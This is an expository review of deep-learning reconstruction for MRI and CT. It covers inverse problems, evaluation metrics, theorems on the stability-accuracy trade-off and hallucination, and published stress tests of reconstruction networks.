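# Deep-learning reconstruction of MRI and CT images, its test scores and its clinical reliability, with a comparison to interpretability research

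## How MRI and CT images are reconstructed and how the methods are scored

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT) scanners are used to make cross-sectional images of the inside of the body. The scanners record indirect measurements, and a computer calculates the image from them in a step called reconstruction. For decades, engineers designed the formulas for this step by hand. Neural networks trained on example scans began to appear at MRI conferences in 2016, according to *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018). They were attractive because a method that can work from fewer or noisier measurements allows a shorter MRI scan or a lower dose of X-rays in CT.

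Many of these networks score very well on test data, and some now run in commercial products. But in experiments, some networks have added structures the patient does not have or removed real ones. Researchers still disagree about how well a good score predicts performance on patients. Much of the disagreement concerns what a fast scan leaves unmeasured and how the scores are calculated.

### What the scanners measure

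A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and records how much each ray weakens. Each reading reflects the total X-ray absorption of the tissue along one line, and the readings from all angles together form the sinogram. Using fewer angles lowers the radiation dose but leaves gaps in the sinogram, while a weaker beam lowers the dose but makes the readings noisier.

An MRI scanner uses magnetic fields and radio pulses to make hydrogen nuclei in the body emit a faint radio signal. It varies the magnetic field across the body so that each sample of the signal gives the strength of one spatial frequency, which is a pattern of stripes with a particular spacing and orientation. The full set of samples is called k-space. Samples near its centre capture broad shapes and overall brightness, while those farther out capture edges and fine texture. A standard calculation called the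 inverse Fourier transform converts the full k-space into an image. Collecting all the samples is slow, and an MRI examination can easily exceed 30 minutes.

One equation covers both machines:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the unknown image, written as a list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements and e is noise. A is the forward model, the known mathematical description of how the scanner turns an image into measurements. In CT, it adds up absorption along each ray. In MRI, it takes the Fourier transform and keeps only the samples the scanner collected. Finding x from y is an inverse problem. The acceleration factor R is the number of measurements a full scan needs divided by the number the scanner takes, so at R = 4 the scanner takes a quarter of the full set.

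An image of two pixels, a and b, shows the difficulty. Its Fourier transform has two entries, the sum a + b and the difference a − b, so a full scan takes two measurements. A scan at R = 2 takes only one. If it measures the sum and gets 20, the image could be (10, 10), (15, 5) or (20, 0). Adding any amount t to one pixel and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged. These changes, of the form (t, −t), make up the null space of the scan. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, describe anything in the null space as invisible to the imaging system. For an MRI image of 320 × 320 pixels, recorded with a single receiver coil at R = 4, the null space has 76,800 of the image's 102,400 dimensions.

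Other changes to the image affect the measurements only slightly. Suppose the two-pixel scanner recorded the sum and one hundredth of the difference. Noise of 0.1 in the second reading would become an error of 10 in the estimated difference. Bhadra and colleagues group such faint components with the null space because the measurements alone cannot determine them reliably.

Hospitals already reduce the problem with parallel imaging, which places several receiver coils around the body. Each coil picks up nearby tissue most strongly, so each supplies a different set of equations about the same image. But noise grows as R rises, and *Advancing MRI Reconstruction* (Safari, Eidex and colleagues, 2025) puts typical clinical use at R = 2 to 4. To go faster, a method has to use information from outside the scan.

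### Filling in what the scan left out

Most methods can be understood as ways of minimising the same quantity:

‖Ax − y‖² + λΨ(x)

The first term, the data fit, is the sum of the squared differences between the real measurements and those that a candidate image x would have produced. The second term, Ψ, is the regulariser, a penalty on images that look implausible, and the number λ sets its weight. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, use this formula to distinguish older methods, in which experts write Ψ explicitly, from newer ones, in which it is implicit in a network's training.

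Compressed sensing, which dates from 2006, uses an explicit Ψ and no training data. It assumes that the image has a sparse description. For example, wavelets break an image into small patterns at different scales, and a modest number of these patterns captures nearly all of most medical images. Ψ is then the sum of the absolute values of the wavelet coefficients. A typical algorithm adjusts the image to fit the measurements better, converts it to wavelets, shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount so that the small ones become zero, converts back, and repeats. It works best if the scanner skips samples at random. Regular gaps in k-space cause aliasing, which produces overlapping ghost copies of the anatomy. Random gaps spread the same error into something closer to noise, which the shrinking step can remove.

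Total variation, a common alternative to wavelets, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. For the two-pixel scan with a sum of 20, it returns (10, 10). If the true values were (15, 5), the reconstruction has lost an edge even though it fits the measurement perfectly. Zbontar and colleagues note that total variation also tends to remove detail from real scans.

Learned reconstruction uses examples in place of the hand-written penalty. Researchers usually collect incomplete measurements, each paired with a good image, and adjust a network's weights until its outputs match the good images as closely as possible on average. Most papers use one of four designs.

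Direct mapping is the simplest method in concept. The network takes the measurements and outputs an image, with no physics built in. If every measurement may influence every pixel, one fully connected layer for a 320 × 320 image needs over ten billion weights.

Clean-up networks start from a rough image instead. In MRI, the software puts zeros wherever the scanner skipped a sample, applies the inverse Fourier transform, and passes the ghosted image to the network. The network is usually a U-Net, which compresses the image through several layers and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. This method is fast, but Çukur and colleagues point out that a purely data-driven network of this kind has no explicit mechanism to keep its output consistent with the measurements.

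Unrolled networks add one. They copy the loop of a classical algorithm for a fixed number of rounds and put a small network inside each. The widely used end-to-end variational network, or VarNet, works on an estimate k of the complete k-space, which each round updates as follows:

new k = k − μM(k − y) + G(k)

M is the sampling mask, equal to 1 where the scanner took a sample and 0 elsewhere, μ is a learned step size, and G is the network. The middle term is the data-consistency step, which pulls the estimate back towards the measurements, but only where M is 1. At every position the scanner skipped, the network's output alone sets the value, so data consistency does not protect against errors in the null space.

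Diffusion models are trained independently of how the scanner takes its measurements. Researchers add noise to complete images and train a network to remove it. To reconstruct a scan, the software starts from pure noise and alternates between using the network to remove a little of it and adjusting the image to better fit the measurements y. The same network can work with many sampling patterns. Reconstruction is slow, and two runs that start from different noise can produce different images that both fit the measurements. Çukur and colleagues rate the visual quality of diffusion models highly, list hallucination among their weaknesses, and place them mainly at the basic research stage.

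### Phantoms, discarded data and the reference image

Scoring a reconstruction requires a reference to compare it with. A phantom provides one, because it is a physical object or simulated image whose content the tester already knows. *Data-Efficient Limited-Angle CT Using Deep Priors and Regularization* (Vahteristo, Liu and Rupp, 2025), for example, addresses a public challenge to recover a disk from X-ray projections that cover only part of the circle. Every pixel in the true image has one of two values. The method needed only twelve examples, eight for training and four for tuning, to achieve results comparable to the best methods trained on synthetic data. With a phantom, the true image is known, but it is less realistic than a patient scan. This one consists of flat regions with sharp edges, which a total-variation penalty favours but human tissue seldom has.

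For patients, the standard substitute is retrospective subsampling. Researchers take a complete scan, delete part of the data, and reconstruct the image from the rest. They also calculate a reference image from the complete data and treat it as the truth when scoring the reconstruction. In CT, the reference usually comes from the full set of angles, as in *CG-GLORE* (2026), which describes an unrolled network for scans with few views.

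The design is easy to run and lets researchers compare many methods on identical data. But the test only imitates a fast scan, because the patient lay in the scanner for the full time, and the retained samples and the reference share whatever movement and noise the full scan contained. The reference is also a noisy estimate, so a reconstruction cleaner than the reference loses points for the difference.

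Retrospective subsampling also needs raw k-space from complete scans, and for years hardly anyone published it. Zbontar and colleagues surveyed the public collections of raw knee data in 2018 and found that the largest held 100 volumes, each the stack of slices from one scan. Most researchers instead used synthetic k-space calculated from finished images. *Implicit data crimes* (2022), by Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, later showed that this can inflate scores because of hidden processing in those images.

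The fastMRI dataset, from New York University's medical school and Facebook's AI research group, was much larger than earlier datasets. It contains complete raw data from 1,594 knee scans and nearly 7,000 brain scans, along with standard rules for discarding data. At R = 4, the rule keeps the central 8 per cent of k-space lines and selects the other lines at random for knees and at equal spacing for brains. A scan of 320 lines would keep about 80, including about 26 in the centre. At R = 8, the central share falls to 4 per cent. The organisers withheld the reference images for the test set, so researchers had to upload their reconstructions to a public leaderboard for scoring.

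fastMRI became the field's default benchmark, and others have built on it. *fastMRI+, Clinical pathology annotations for knee and brain* added labels for disease and injury, and *FastMRI Prostate* added scans of 312 patients in 2023. The original knee and brain data come entirely from scanners made by Siemens. Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicMRI*, have since released 3,150 raw volumes of the spine, shoulder, hip and other joints, although these too come from one manufacturer.

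### What the scores count

The normalised root-mean-square error, NRMSE, divides the size of the error by the size of the reference image:

NRMSE = ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖

where x̂ is the reconstruction, x the reference, and ‖·‖ the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. Zero is perfect. Zbontar and colleagues report the square of this quantity, NMSE, and other papers divide by the range of pixel values instead, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. Many MRI papers give the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, which puts the squared error on a logarithmic scale in decibels; higher is better, and a gain of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

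Structural similarity, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images, 7 × 7 pixels in fastMRI. For each pair of windows it calculates

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightnesses, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, σ₁₂ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by something close to zero. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. The published figure is an average over all windows, and 1 means identical images.

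Both scores are calculated over the whole image, but a lesion usually fills only a small part of it. Suppose a reference image of 320 × 320 pixels has a brightness of about 100 except in a lesion of 5 × 5 pixels, where the brightness is 150. If a reconstruction replaces the lesion with ordinary tissue, the error is 50 in each of 25 pixels. This gives an error size of √(25 × 50²) = 250, against an image size of about 320 × 100 = 32,000. The missing lesion alone gives an NRMSE of about 0.008.

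Real reconstructions also have other errors, and the squares of the errors in separate pixels add up. The classical baseline in the fastMRI paper reached an NMSE of 0.0198 on one type of knee scan at R = 4, which is an NRMSE of about 0.14. If errors elsewhere in the image already amount to an NRMSE of 0.1400, erasing the lesion raises it to 0.1402. A method that keeps the lesion but is slightly noisier, at 0.1410, ranks below the one that erases it. SSIM is little more sensitive to the loss, because only 121 of the roughly 98,600 windows touch the lesion. If the similarity in every one of them fell from 1 to 0, the average would drop by about 0.001.

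Whole-image scores are still some guide to how well a method recovers small detail. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) measured the error only inside the regions marked as abnormal in 22 fastMRI knee images. The four methods they compared ranked in the same order as on whole-image SSIM, with VarNet first and compressed sensing last. In this small sample, methods that were better overall also tended to be better at small features. An average ranking still cannot show whether a reconstruction preserved a tear in an individual patient's knee.

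### Instability, hallucination and loss of accuracy on new data

Critics of learned reconstruction have reported several kinds of failure, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

Instability is a large change in the reconstruction caused by a very small change in the input. Bhadra and colleagues express the opposite property, stability, as an inequality: if two sets of measurements y₁ and y₂ lead to images x̂₁ and x̂₂, then

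‖x̂₁ − x̂₂‖ ≤ α‖y₁ − y₂‖

for some acceptably small number α. The two-pixel scanner that recorded the difference at one hundredth of its strength fails this test under plain inversion, since noise in that reading comes out a hundred times larger. Instability is a property of the method's response to change, and a tester can look for it without knowing what the patient's anatomy really is.

A hallucination is a realistic-looking error in which the reconstruction adds a detail that is not in the patient or omits one that is. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces an example of each from earlier work: a brain image with an extra fold, and a knee image that fails to show a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the joint. Older methods make errors too, but their streaks and blocky patches often look like errors. *sFRC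 for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) identifies plausibility as the main problem, because a doctor may mistake the false structure for anatomy. Bhadra and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for false structures that come from the method's prior assumptions and that the measurements could not have produced. Under either definition, detecting a hallucination requires some independent knowledge of what is actually at that spot in the patient.

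Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as scans from another scanner, of another body part or of another type. It reduces accuracy, though the effect may be only extra blur or noise. Arguello and colleagues measured it by training the same kind of VarNet on two datasets at R = 8. On their own joint and spine scans, the network trained on matching data reached 38.6 decibels and the one trained on fastMRI reached 34.8, which means its squared error was well over twice as large. Distribution shift also affects compressed sensing, because someone has to tune λ on some set of images. When Darestani and colleagues moved from fastMRI knee scans to knee scans from a different collection, compressed sensing lost about as much SSIM as the networks did.

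These failures can occur together or separately. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* describes a method that searches for slight changes to the input that make a network hallucinate. A hallucination triggered this way is also an instability. By contrast, a program that always splits the two-pixel sum evenly is very stable, returning (10, 10) for a reading of 20 and (10.05, 10.05) for 20.1, but it erases every edge.

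## Why an accurate reconstruction can invent or lose detail, in theory

A method can recover an edge that the scanner barely registers only if it reacts strongly to very small differences in the measurements, but noise also produces such differences. Mathematicians have proved a series of theorems about this conflict. Most of them hold for any reconstruction method, with or without a neural network, and the central one takes a few lines to derive.

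### The trade-off between accuracy and stability

Let f(y) be the image that a method returns for the measurements y. Take two images x and x′ whose noise-free measurements, Ax and Ax′, differ by only η, and suppose the method recovers each image to within ε. The straight line from x to x′ is no longer than a detour through the two reconstructions, so

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − f(Ax)‖ + ‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ + ‖f(Ax′) − x′‖

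The first and last terms on the right are at most ε each. Moving them to the other side gives

‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − 2ε

The output therefore changes by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2ε when the input changes by η.

Suppose a scanner takes a single reading of a two-pixel image, equal to the first pixel plus one hundredth of the second, so that A = (1, 0.01). The image x = (1, 0) gives a reading of 1, and x′ = (1, 1) gives 1.01. The images are 1 apart, but their readings are only 0.01 apart. A method that recovers both images to within 0.05 must therefore change its output by at least 0.9 when the reading changes by 0.01, which is 90 times as much.

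Suppose the patient's true image is (1, 0) and noise adds 0.01 to the reading. The scanner records 1.01, exactly what (1, 1) would have given without noise, and the method returns an image within 0.05 of (1, 1). The second pixel is bright although nothing is there. If the true image is (1, 1) and the noise is −0.01, the method erases a real detail.

A designer can make a method more stable by giving up accuracy. If the output may change by at most L times as much as the input, the same algebra shows that the larger of the two errors is at least (‖x − x′‖ − Lη)/2. In the example, this bound is 0.495 for L = 1, 0.45 for L = 10 and 0.05 for L = 90. A method with L = 1 can do little better than return (1, 0.5) every time, with a grey second pixel that is off by 0.5 for both patients.

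Greater sensitivity does not help when η is zero. The difference between the two images then lies in the null space, so the method returns the same reconstruction for both. For at least one of the images, that reconstruction is wrong by at least half the distance between them.

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) includes the trade-off among its theorems; "kernel" is another word for null space. The paper appeared in SIAM Review in 2025 and is a theoretical counterpart to experiments such as a stress test of six networks. Its version of the trade-off uses one number for both ε and η. With both set to 0.05, it guarantees only a factor of 18 in the example above, where the separate numbers give 90. But it also shows that a method is unstable if it recovers x well and turns a nearly indistinguishable x′ into something far from x, whether or not that output is correct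 for x′.

A training set can create these conditions by accident. If it contains two images that differ by something the scanner barely registers, and training drives the error on both close to zero, the network is unstable near those images. Gottschling and colleagues illustrate the effect with three networks trained on the same images, using about 17 per cent of the full measurements. The training measurements were noise-free for one network, slightly noisy for another and very noisy for the third. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the one trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable.

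The trade-off also appears when a scanner takes enough measurements to determine the image in principle but registers some components of the image very weakly. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analysed this case for neural networks in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*.

### Stable methods that still hallucinate

A stable method can still invent detail. With the same scanner, let f(y) = (y − 0.01, 1). A change in the reading never causes a larger change in the output. If the patient's image is (1, 1), the reading is 1.01 and the method reconstructs the image exactly. If the image is (1, 0), the reading is 1 and the method returns (0.99, 1), which shows a bright second pixel where the true image has a dark one.

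Gottschling and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the scanner barely registers a detail d, so that ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ for a small δ, and a method recovers the image x + d to within δ. Suppose also that any change in the method's input changes its output by at most L times as much. Then, for any noise no larger than δ, the method reconstructs the detail-free image x as x + d, to within (1 + 2L)δ. They call this detail transfer. In a hospital, it could produce a false lesion or, with the roles of x and x + d reversed, a missing one.

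They also prove that a network with this fault always exists, but the one in the proof has all its output weights set to zero and returns the same picture for every patient. Their experiments are more informative. In one, they drew a cartoon mouse and a thumb into a brain image and trained a network at R = 5 to recover it. They had designed the mouse to lie in the null space, while the thumb changed the measurements noticeably. Given a scan of the same brain without either shape, the network drew the mouse and left out the thumb. A CT network trained for 50 viewing angles did the same with a set of letters. The networks failed as the theorem predicts, but only after the researchers chose a detail that barely changed the measurements and trained the network to reproduce it.

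Another of their theorems concerns a method that has a small error on every image in some finite set, which may include both the training and test images. There are then infinitely many larger collections of images, each containing that set, on which the method hallucinates with high probability. If an image drawn at random from such a collection belongs to the original set with probability at most q, the method gets a detail wrong with probability at least 1 − q. A perfect test score therefore does not rule out frequent hallucination on other images of the same general kind.

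The "high probability" comes from how the proof builds the larger collection. The proof takes one image from the original set and adds many copies of it, each with the same nearly invisible detail multiplied by a different complex number of size 1. The method returns something close to the original image for every copy, so it always misses the detail. Every added image is chosen to make the method fail. The theorem does not address whether hospital scans resemble such a collection, which is a question about anatomy.

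The same theorem also shows that if the designer knows the larger collection, an algorithm can avoid the error by producing a suitable network for each new scan. The algorithm compares the scan's measurements with those of known images and calculates the missing detail from the tiny difference between them. This requires noise-free measurements and exact arithmetic on real numbers, which hospitals don't have.

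### Ordinary noise and the best possible method

The derivation above used noise of exactly the wrong size and sign, but Gottschling and colleagues also consider random noise. If a method meets the conditions of the trade-off theorem and the noise can take any value, however unlikely, then the probability of a large error is greater than zero. They describe such errors as "not rare events".

A probability greater than zero can still be very small, and the theorem covers large and small probabilities alike. Suppose that the method in the example switches abruptly from (1, 0) to (1, 1) at a reading of 1.005, and that the true image is (1, 0). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, it pushes the reading past the switch in about 16 per cent of scans. If the standard deviation is 0.0005, the noise has to be at least ten standard deviations above its average to do so, which happens in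 fewer than one in 10²³ scans.

A second part of the result raises the probability as close to 1 as desired, but by choosing noise whose average is already shifted in the harmful direction. Gottschling and colleagues acknowledge that they make no claim in this part about how widely the noise varies. They then show that, under extra conditions, the variation can shrink towards zero as the number of measurements grows.

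They give two examples with real networks. Noise with an average of zero caused DeepMRI-net, a network for accelerated MRI, to remove a feature from an image reconstructed from 33 per cent of the measurements. For AUTOMAP, a network that maps measurements directly to an image, they used noise whose average came from harmful perturbations calculated for a different image, and it caused damage that a practitioner could easily recognise. The zero-average noise is closer to what a scanner produces, and the error it caused is harder to spot.

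Even without noise, reducing a network's training error can move it away from the best available method. For example, the scanner described earlier, which measures only the sum of two pixels, gives 20 for both (15, 5) and (5, 15). If these are the only possible images, the answer with the smallest worst-case error is (10, 10), which is off by about 7.1 in either case. A network trained only on (15, 5) learns to return it perfectly, but is off by about 14.1 when the image is (5, 15). Gottschling and colleagues prove that this happens for infinitely many sets of images, and that for some other sets no stable method can reach a small error.

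The same algebra applies to compressed sensing, but its theory requires a sampling pattern that never gives nearly identical measurements for two substantially different images with sparse descriptions. With such a pattern, a method restricted to sparse images can be both accurate and stable. The guarantee depends on the patient's anatomy being sparse enough. Gottschling and colleagues note that experiments have found some of the same problems in hand-designed methods, though arguably in less dramatic form.

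### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

The results so far concern information missing from the measurements, but the search for a good network can fail even when the measurements are good. Antun and Colbrook's lectures, *On the barriers of AI and the trade-off between stability and accuracy* (2021), list three ways this might happen: a good network might not exist, one might exist that no algorithm can construct, or an algorithm might need too many training examples to be practical. They set the first aside because existing theory already suggests that networks can approximate whatever is needed.

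In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2021; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022), Colbrook, Antun and Hansen prove that the other two failures occur. They construct well-conditioned problems, meaning roughly that small changes in the data do not have unreasonably large effects on the solution. Accurate networks provably exist for these problems, but no training algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can find those networks.

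As a simplified example, suppose the correct network has one set of weights when a quantity t in the data is negative and a very different set when t is positive. A computer reads only finitely many digits of t. If those digits are all zero, it cannot determine which set is correct, and reading more digits may not help.

The barrier in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* depends on how much accuracy the user demands, so it may not affect a user who accepts slightly less. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems for which no algorithm has a better than even chance of computing a network correct to K digits. For the same problems, an algorithm can reach K − 1 digits but needs arbitrarily many training examples, while a limited number of examples is enough for K − 2 digits.

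As *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) explains, Colbrook and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network when the images have "sparsity in levels", meaning that only a limited number of wavelet coefficients matter at each scale. Their example, FIRENET, is an unrolled network that relies on much the same assumption as compressed sensing.

Boche (2025) later examined this question of computability for inverse problems more generally, comparing digital computers with idealised machines that calculate with exact real numbers. Boche found that the idealised machines could solve inverse problems reliably under fairly general conditions, but that there is no such guarantee for digital computers. Gottschling and colleagues' algorithm for avoiding hallucinations is written for the idealised machines.

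The computability result is less directly relevant to MRI and CT than the null space. It shows that training may not produce a good network even when one provably exists. But the proofs rely on specially constructed problems, and an imaging network accurate to two or three digits would already be very good.

### How large an unavoidable hallucination can be

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) try to quantify the problem. They start from a set of realistic images and an upper limit on the noise. For any measurements y, the feasible set contains every realistic image that could have produced y with noise below the limit. The diameter of this set is the largest distance between any two images in it. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements.

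In the example with A = (1, 0.01), let the realistic images be (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let the noise stay below 0.02. A reading of 1 could come from the first image without noise or from the second with noise of −0.01. The feasible set contains both images, and its diameter is 1. By an earlier theorem, every method has a worst-case error of at least half the worst-case kernel size, which means at least 0.5 here. If a better scanner keeps the noise below 0.005, no reading fits both images, so the worst-case kernel size falls to zero and a method can be right every time.

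They define a hallucination as a case where the method produces a realistic image x + d, or something close to it, instead of the true image x. For every noise value in some chosen set, the output must lie within a given tolerance of x + d and at least that far from x. For one of those values, the output must include x + d itself. A tester can measure these distances only within a region of interest, if preferred.

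The theorems repeatedly use two conditions, that a method's outputs are realistic and that they are consistent. An output is consistent if scanning it would reproduce the actual measurements to within the noise limit. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a consistent method can hallucinate only details whose own measurements are at most twice the noise limit. Checking a reconstruction against the measurements therefore rules out false structures that the scanner would clearly have registered. If the outputs are also realistic, no hallucination can exceed the worst-case kernel size.

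Their main theorem gives exact conditions for hallucination when the tolerance is no more than half the size of d. A consistent method with realistic outputs then hallucinates d on x if and only if it reconstructs x + d to within the tolerance from the same measurements, and exactly from at least one of them. This is because a noisy measurement of x is also a measurement of x + d with different noise, so an output that is accurate for a patient whose true image is x + d is a hallucination for a patient whose true image is x. A tester can therefore look for hallucinations without knowing which image is true, and some practical detection tools use the same idea.

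Small hallucinations are unavoidable if a method with realistic outputs is so stable that its output hardly changes under any permitted noise, or if it is consistent and returns a single image or several that are nearly alike. Suppose the feasible set for some measurements has diameter D. Any realistic image the method returns is at least D/2 away from some member of the set, so at any tolerance below D/2 the method hallucinates on some patient who could have produced those measurements.

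The theorem does not apply to a method that drops one of these properties. Such a method can return (1, 0.5), which is not a realistic image, or return both (1, 0) and (1, 1) to show the doctor that the scan cannot distinguish them. A diffusion model run many times could return both, if its samples cover the alternatives. Adding noise during training, the remedy for instability in the three-network experiment, does not by itself protect against hallucination, because it produces the kind of stability that the theorem covers. Reducing D requires different measurements, less noise or a narrower set of possible images.

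Iagaru and colleagues first tested the role of noise on small pictures of handwritten digits. They blurred each picture, shrank it from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels and trained networks to restore it, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations on the first 100 test pictures, even for the omitted digits. No two pictures in the dataset had exactly the same small version, so the worst-case kernel size was zero. Networks trained with noise did hallucinate, for example by turning a 4 into a 9, and did so more often at the higher noise level.

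### Hiding cysts and vessels in brain scans

For MRI, Iagaru and colleagues used more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices and the dataset's standard U-Net. They combined the signals from the receiver coils into a single image and simulated a scan at R = 8 that kept the 22 central lines of k-space.

They first looked for two real images with nearly the same measurements and found none. Even for the closest pairs in the dataset, the U-Net reproduced details that distinguished the two images, so the difference between their measurements was more than noise. They then built pairs artificially by taking a detail from one scan, removing every part of it that the simulated scanner would register, and blending the remainder into another scan. The altered scan gave almost the same measurements as the unaltered one.

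They made four realistic altered images, one with added blood vessels, one with vessels removed, one with a replaced ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity in the brain) and one with an added pineal cyst. When they passed the measurements of each altered image to the U-Net, it returned something close to its reconstruction of the original, without the change. If a patient's anatomy had matched the altered image, the network would have missed the cyst or the added vessels. In one such case, the hallucination persisted when they added slight noise to the measurements. The output stayed about ninety times closer to the network's first, wrong reconstruction than to the image treated as true.

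The fifth example, a mass, was different because the simulated scan measured a substantial part of it. The part that the scan could not measure did not resemble the original mass, so a consistent method could neither invent that mass nor erase it completely. Iagaru and colleagues were unsure whether the altered image was still realistic. If it was, the U-Net had again missed a potentially significant abnormality, though one that looked different from the original mass. The acceleration factor R was the same in all five examples, so it does not by itself determine which abnormalities are at risk.

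The cyst, the vessels and the mass are single examples. For a larger test, the researchers generated 2,000 pairs by swapping ventricles, which sit in nearly the same place in most brains. They kept 1,686 after discarding pairs whose measurements differed too much, pairs with inconsistent reconstructions, and pairs whose two network reconstructions differed too much relative to the detail.

For each pair, they compared the U-Net's larger error with half the distance between the two images. By the triangle inequality, the larger error of any single output must be at least that half-distance, so errors above it are no evidence about the network. The errors were rarely close to this minimum but were of the same order of magnitude, so half the distance between two plausible images is a rough guide to how wrong this network may be. The network usually returned a ventricle that matched neither image.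 The figure of 1,686 out of 2,000 is not a hallucination rate, because the researchers constructed every pair to be hard to distinguish, and one of the filters removed cases in which the network had distinguished the two images.

### How often real patients fall into these cases

The theorems prove that every accurate method fails on certain pairs of images, but not how many patients' images belong to such a pair. A large null space does not mean that many do, because most of the changes it contains do not look like anatomy. The fastMRI experiment shows that some of them do, at R = 8 with a single simulated coil. Hospital scanners use several coils and usually run at a lower R, so their measurements might capture some of the pasted details.

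The answer also depends on the noise. Iagaru and colleagues could not determine a relevant noise limit for accelerated MRI, and without one, we cannot tell which images belong to the same feasible set. Their evidence from patients comes from a hospital study of a commercial product.

The researchers' failure to find natural pairs in fastMRI is only weakly reassuring. The same kind of search found pairs in satellite photographs after they cut the photographs into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They could do this because each pixel in the low-resolution satellite image depends only on a small neighbourhood. In MRI, every k-space sample depends on the whole slice, so a search has to compare whole slices. Two people's heads differ in shape and position almost everywhere, so even a very large collection might not contain two slices that match except for a cyst.

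## Stress tests with tiny perturbations, inserted details and changed sampling

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six published networks for MRI and CT that had strong reported results and very different designs. They searched by computer for small changes to a scan that would make a network fail, drew small symbols into images to see whether the networks would keep them, and varied the number of measurements. As a control, they reconstructed the same data with compressed sensing.

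The study showed that severe failures exist. Researchers have since disputed whether these failures are specific to neural networks and whether a real scanner would ever produce the inputs that cause them.

### How the search works

The search starts with an image x, its measurements y = Ax and a trained network f. It looks for a change to the image, r, that is too small to notice but makes f(y + Ar) − f(y) large. The quantity it maximises is

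½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The first term rewards a large change in the reconstruction, while the second penalises a large change in the image. λ sets the balance between them. The program starts with faint random noise, then repeatedly calculates how each pixel of r affects the total and shifts all the pixels slightly to increase it. This requires complete access to the network's weights. Researchers call the result an adversarial perturbation. The name comes from image classification, where an invisible change to a photograph can switch a network's label from "cat" to "fire truck".

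In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), the preprint of the same study, Antun, Renna and colleagues explain that the search has no built-in stopping point and that different settings produce different perturbations. They tried various settings and published pictures from the final settings. The pictures therefore show how badly a network can fail on a particular image, but not how often it fails.

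For Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, Antun and colleagues stopped the search for perturbations at three points, which gave three of increasing strength. The strongest produced an image so distorted that a doctor would reject it. The weakest would be the most dangerous in a hospital, because it was invisible in the input and produced false structure that they judged hard to dismiss as unphysical.

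AUTOMAP failed differently. The researchers drew a small heart symbol into a brain image and added increasingly large perturbations to the measurements. The heart faded from the reconstruction and then disappeared. The damage looked like ordinary MRI noise, so a radiologist might have no particular reason to distrust the image. MRI-VN, an unrolled network for knee scans, produced misleading artefacts after a barely visible change. The CT network Med 50 was more stable than the previous three networks but still produced severe artefacts.

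### Symbols, letters and extra measurements

For the second test, the researchers drew playing-card suits and the words "CAN U SEE IT" into the images. They calculated the measurements the altered images would give and checked whether the details were still visible in the reconstructions. They argued that a network that recovers such symbols will probably recover other details of the same size.

The third test varied the number of measurements and tracked the PSNR. It covered five of the networks, because AUTOMAP accepts only a fixed number of inputs. The percentages in the table are the share of a full MRI scan that each network received in training.

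| Network | Scan | Training data | Tiny perturbations | Inserted details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, one coil, 60% | 50,000 brain images from 131 people, with noise added to the measurements | Severe damage | Kept | Not possible |
| DAGAN | MRI, one coil, 20% | 15,912 brain images | No result given | Badly blurred | Worse |
| Deep MRI | MRI, one coil, 33% | Heart scans of 5 people | Severe damage | Kept | Better |
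| Ell 50 | CT, 50 angles | 475 simulated images of ellipses | No result given | All lost | Worse, with the steepest fall |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 angles | 475 CT images from patients | Moderately unstable, with severe artefacts | No result given | Worse, but less steeply |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15 coils, 15% | 200 knee images from 10 people | Misleading artefacts | Partly degraded | No improvement |

Ell 50 erased every symbol and letter, which Antun and colleagues did not find entirely surprising because its developers had trained it only on simulated ellipses. They published no symbol test for Med 50, which has the same architecture and differs only in its training images. The study therefore lacks the direct comparison that would show how much training on ellipses contributed to the failure.

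A network can sometimes reproduce details that were missing from its training data. Deep MRI's training data contained no card symbols or text, but the network reproduced them clearly, even when the researchers cut the measurements from 33 to 25 per cent of a full scan. However, it was also one of the networks that tiny perturbations damaged most.

Antun and colleagues describe all three kinds of failure as instabilities. But if instability means a large response to a small change, Ell 50 had the opposite fault, because its output did not respond to a clearly visible change. Deep MRI responded strongly to both real details and harmful perturbations. The researchers noticed that networks that did very well on one of these two tests tended to do badly on the other. This fits the proof that accuracy can force instability, although only three of the six networks have published results for both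 tests.

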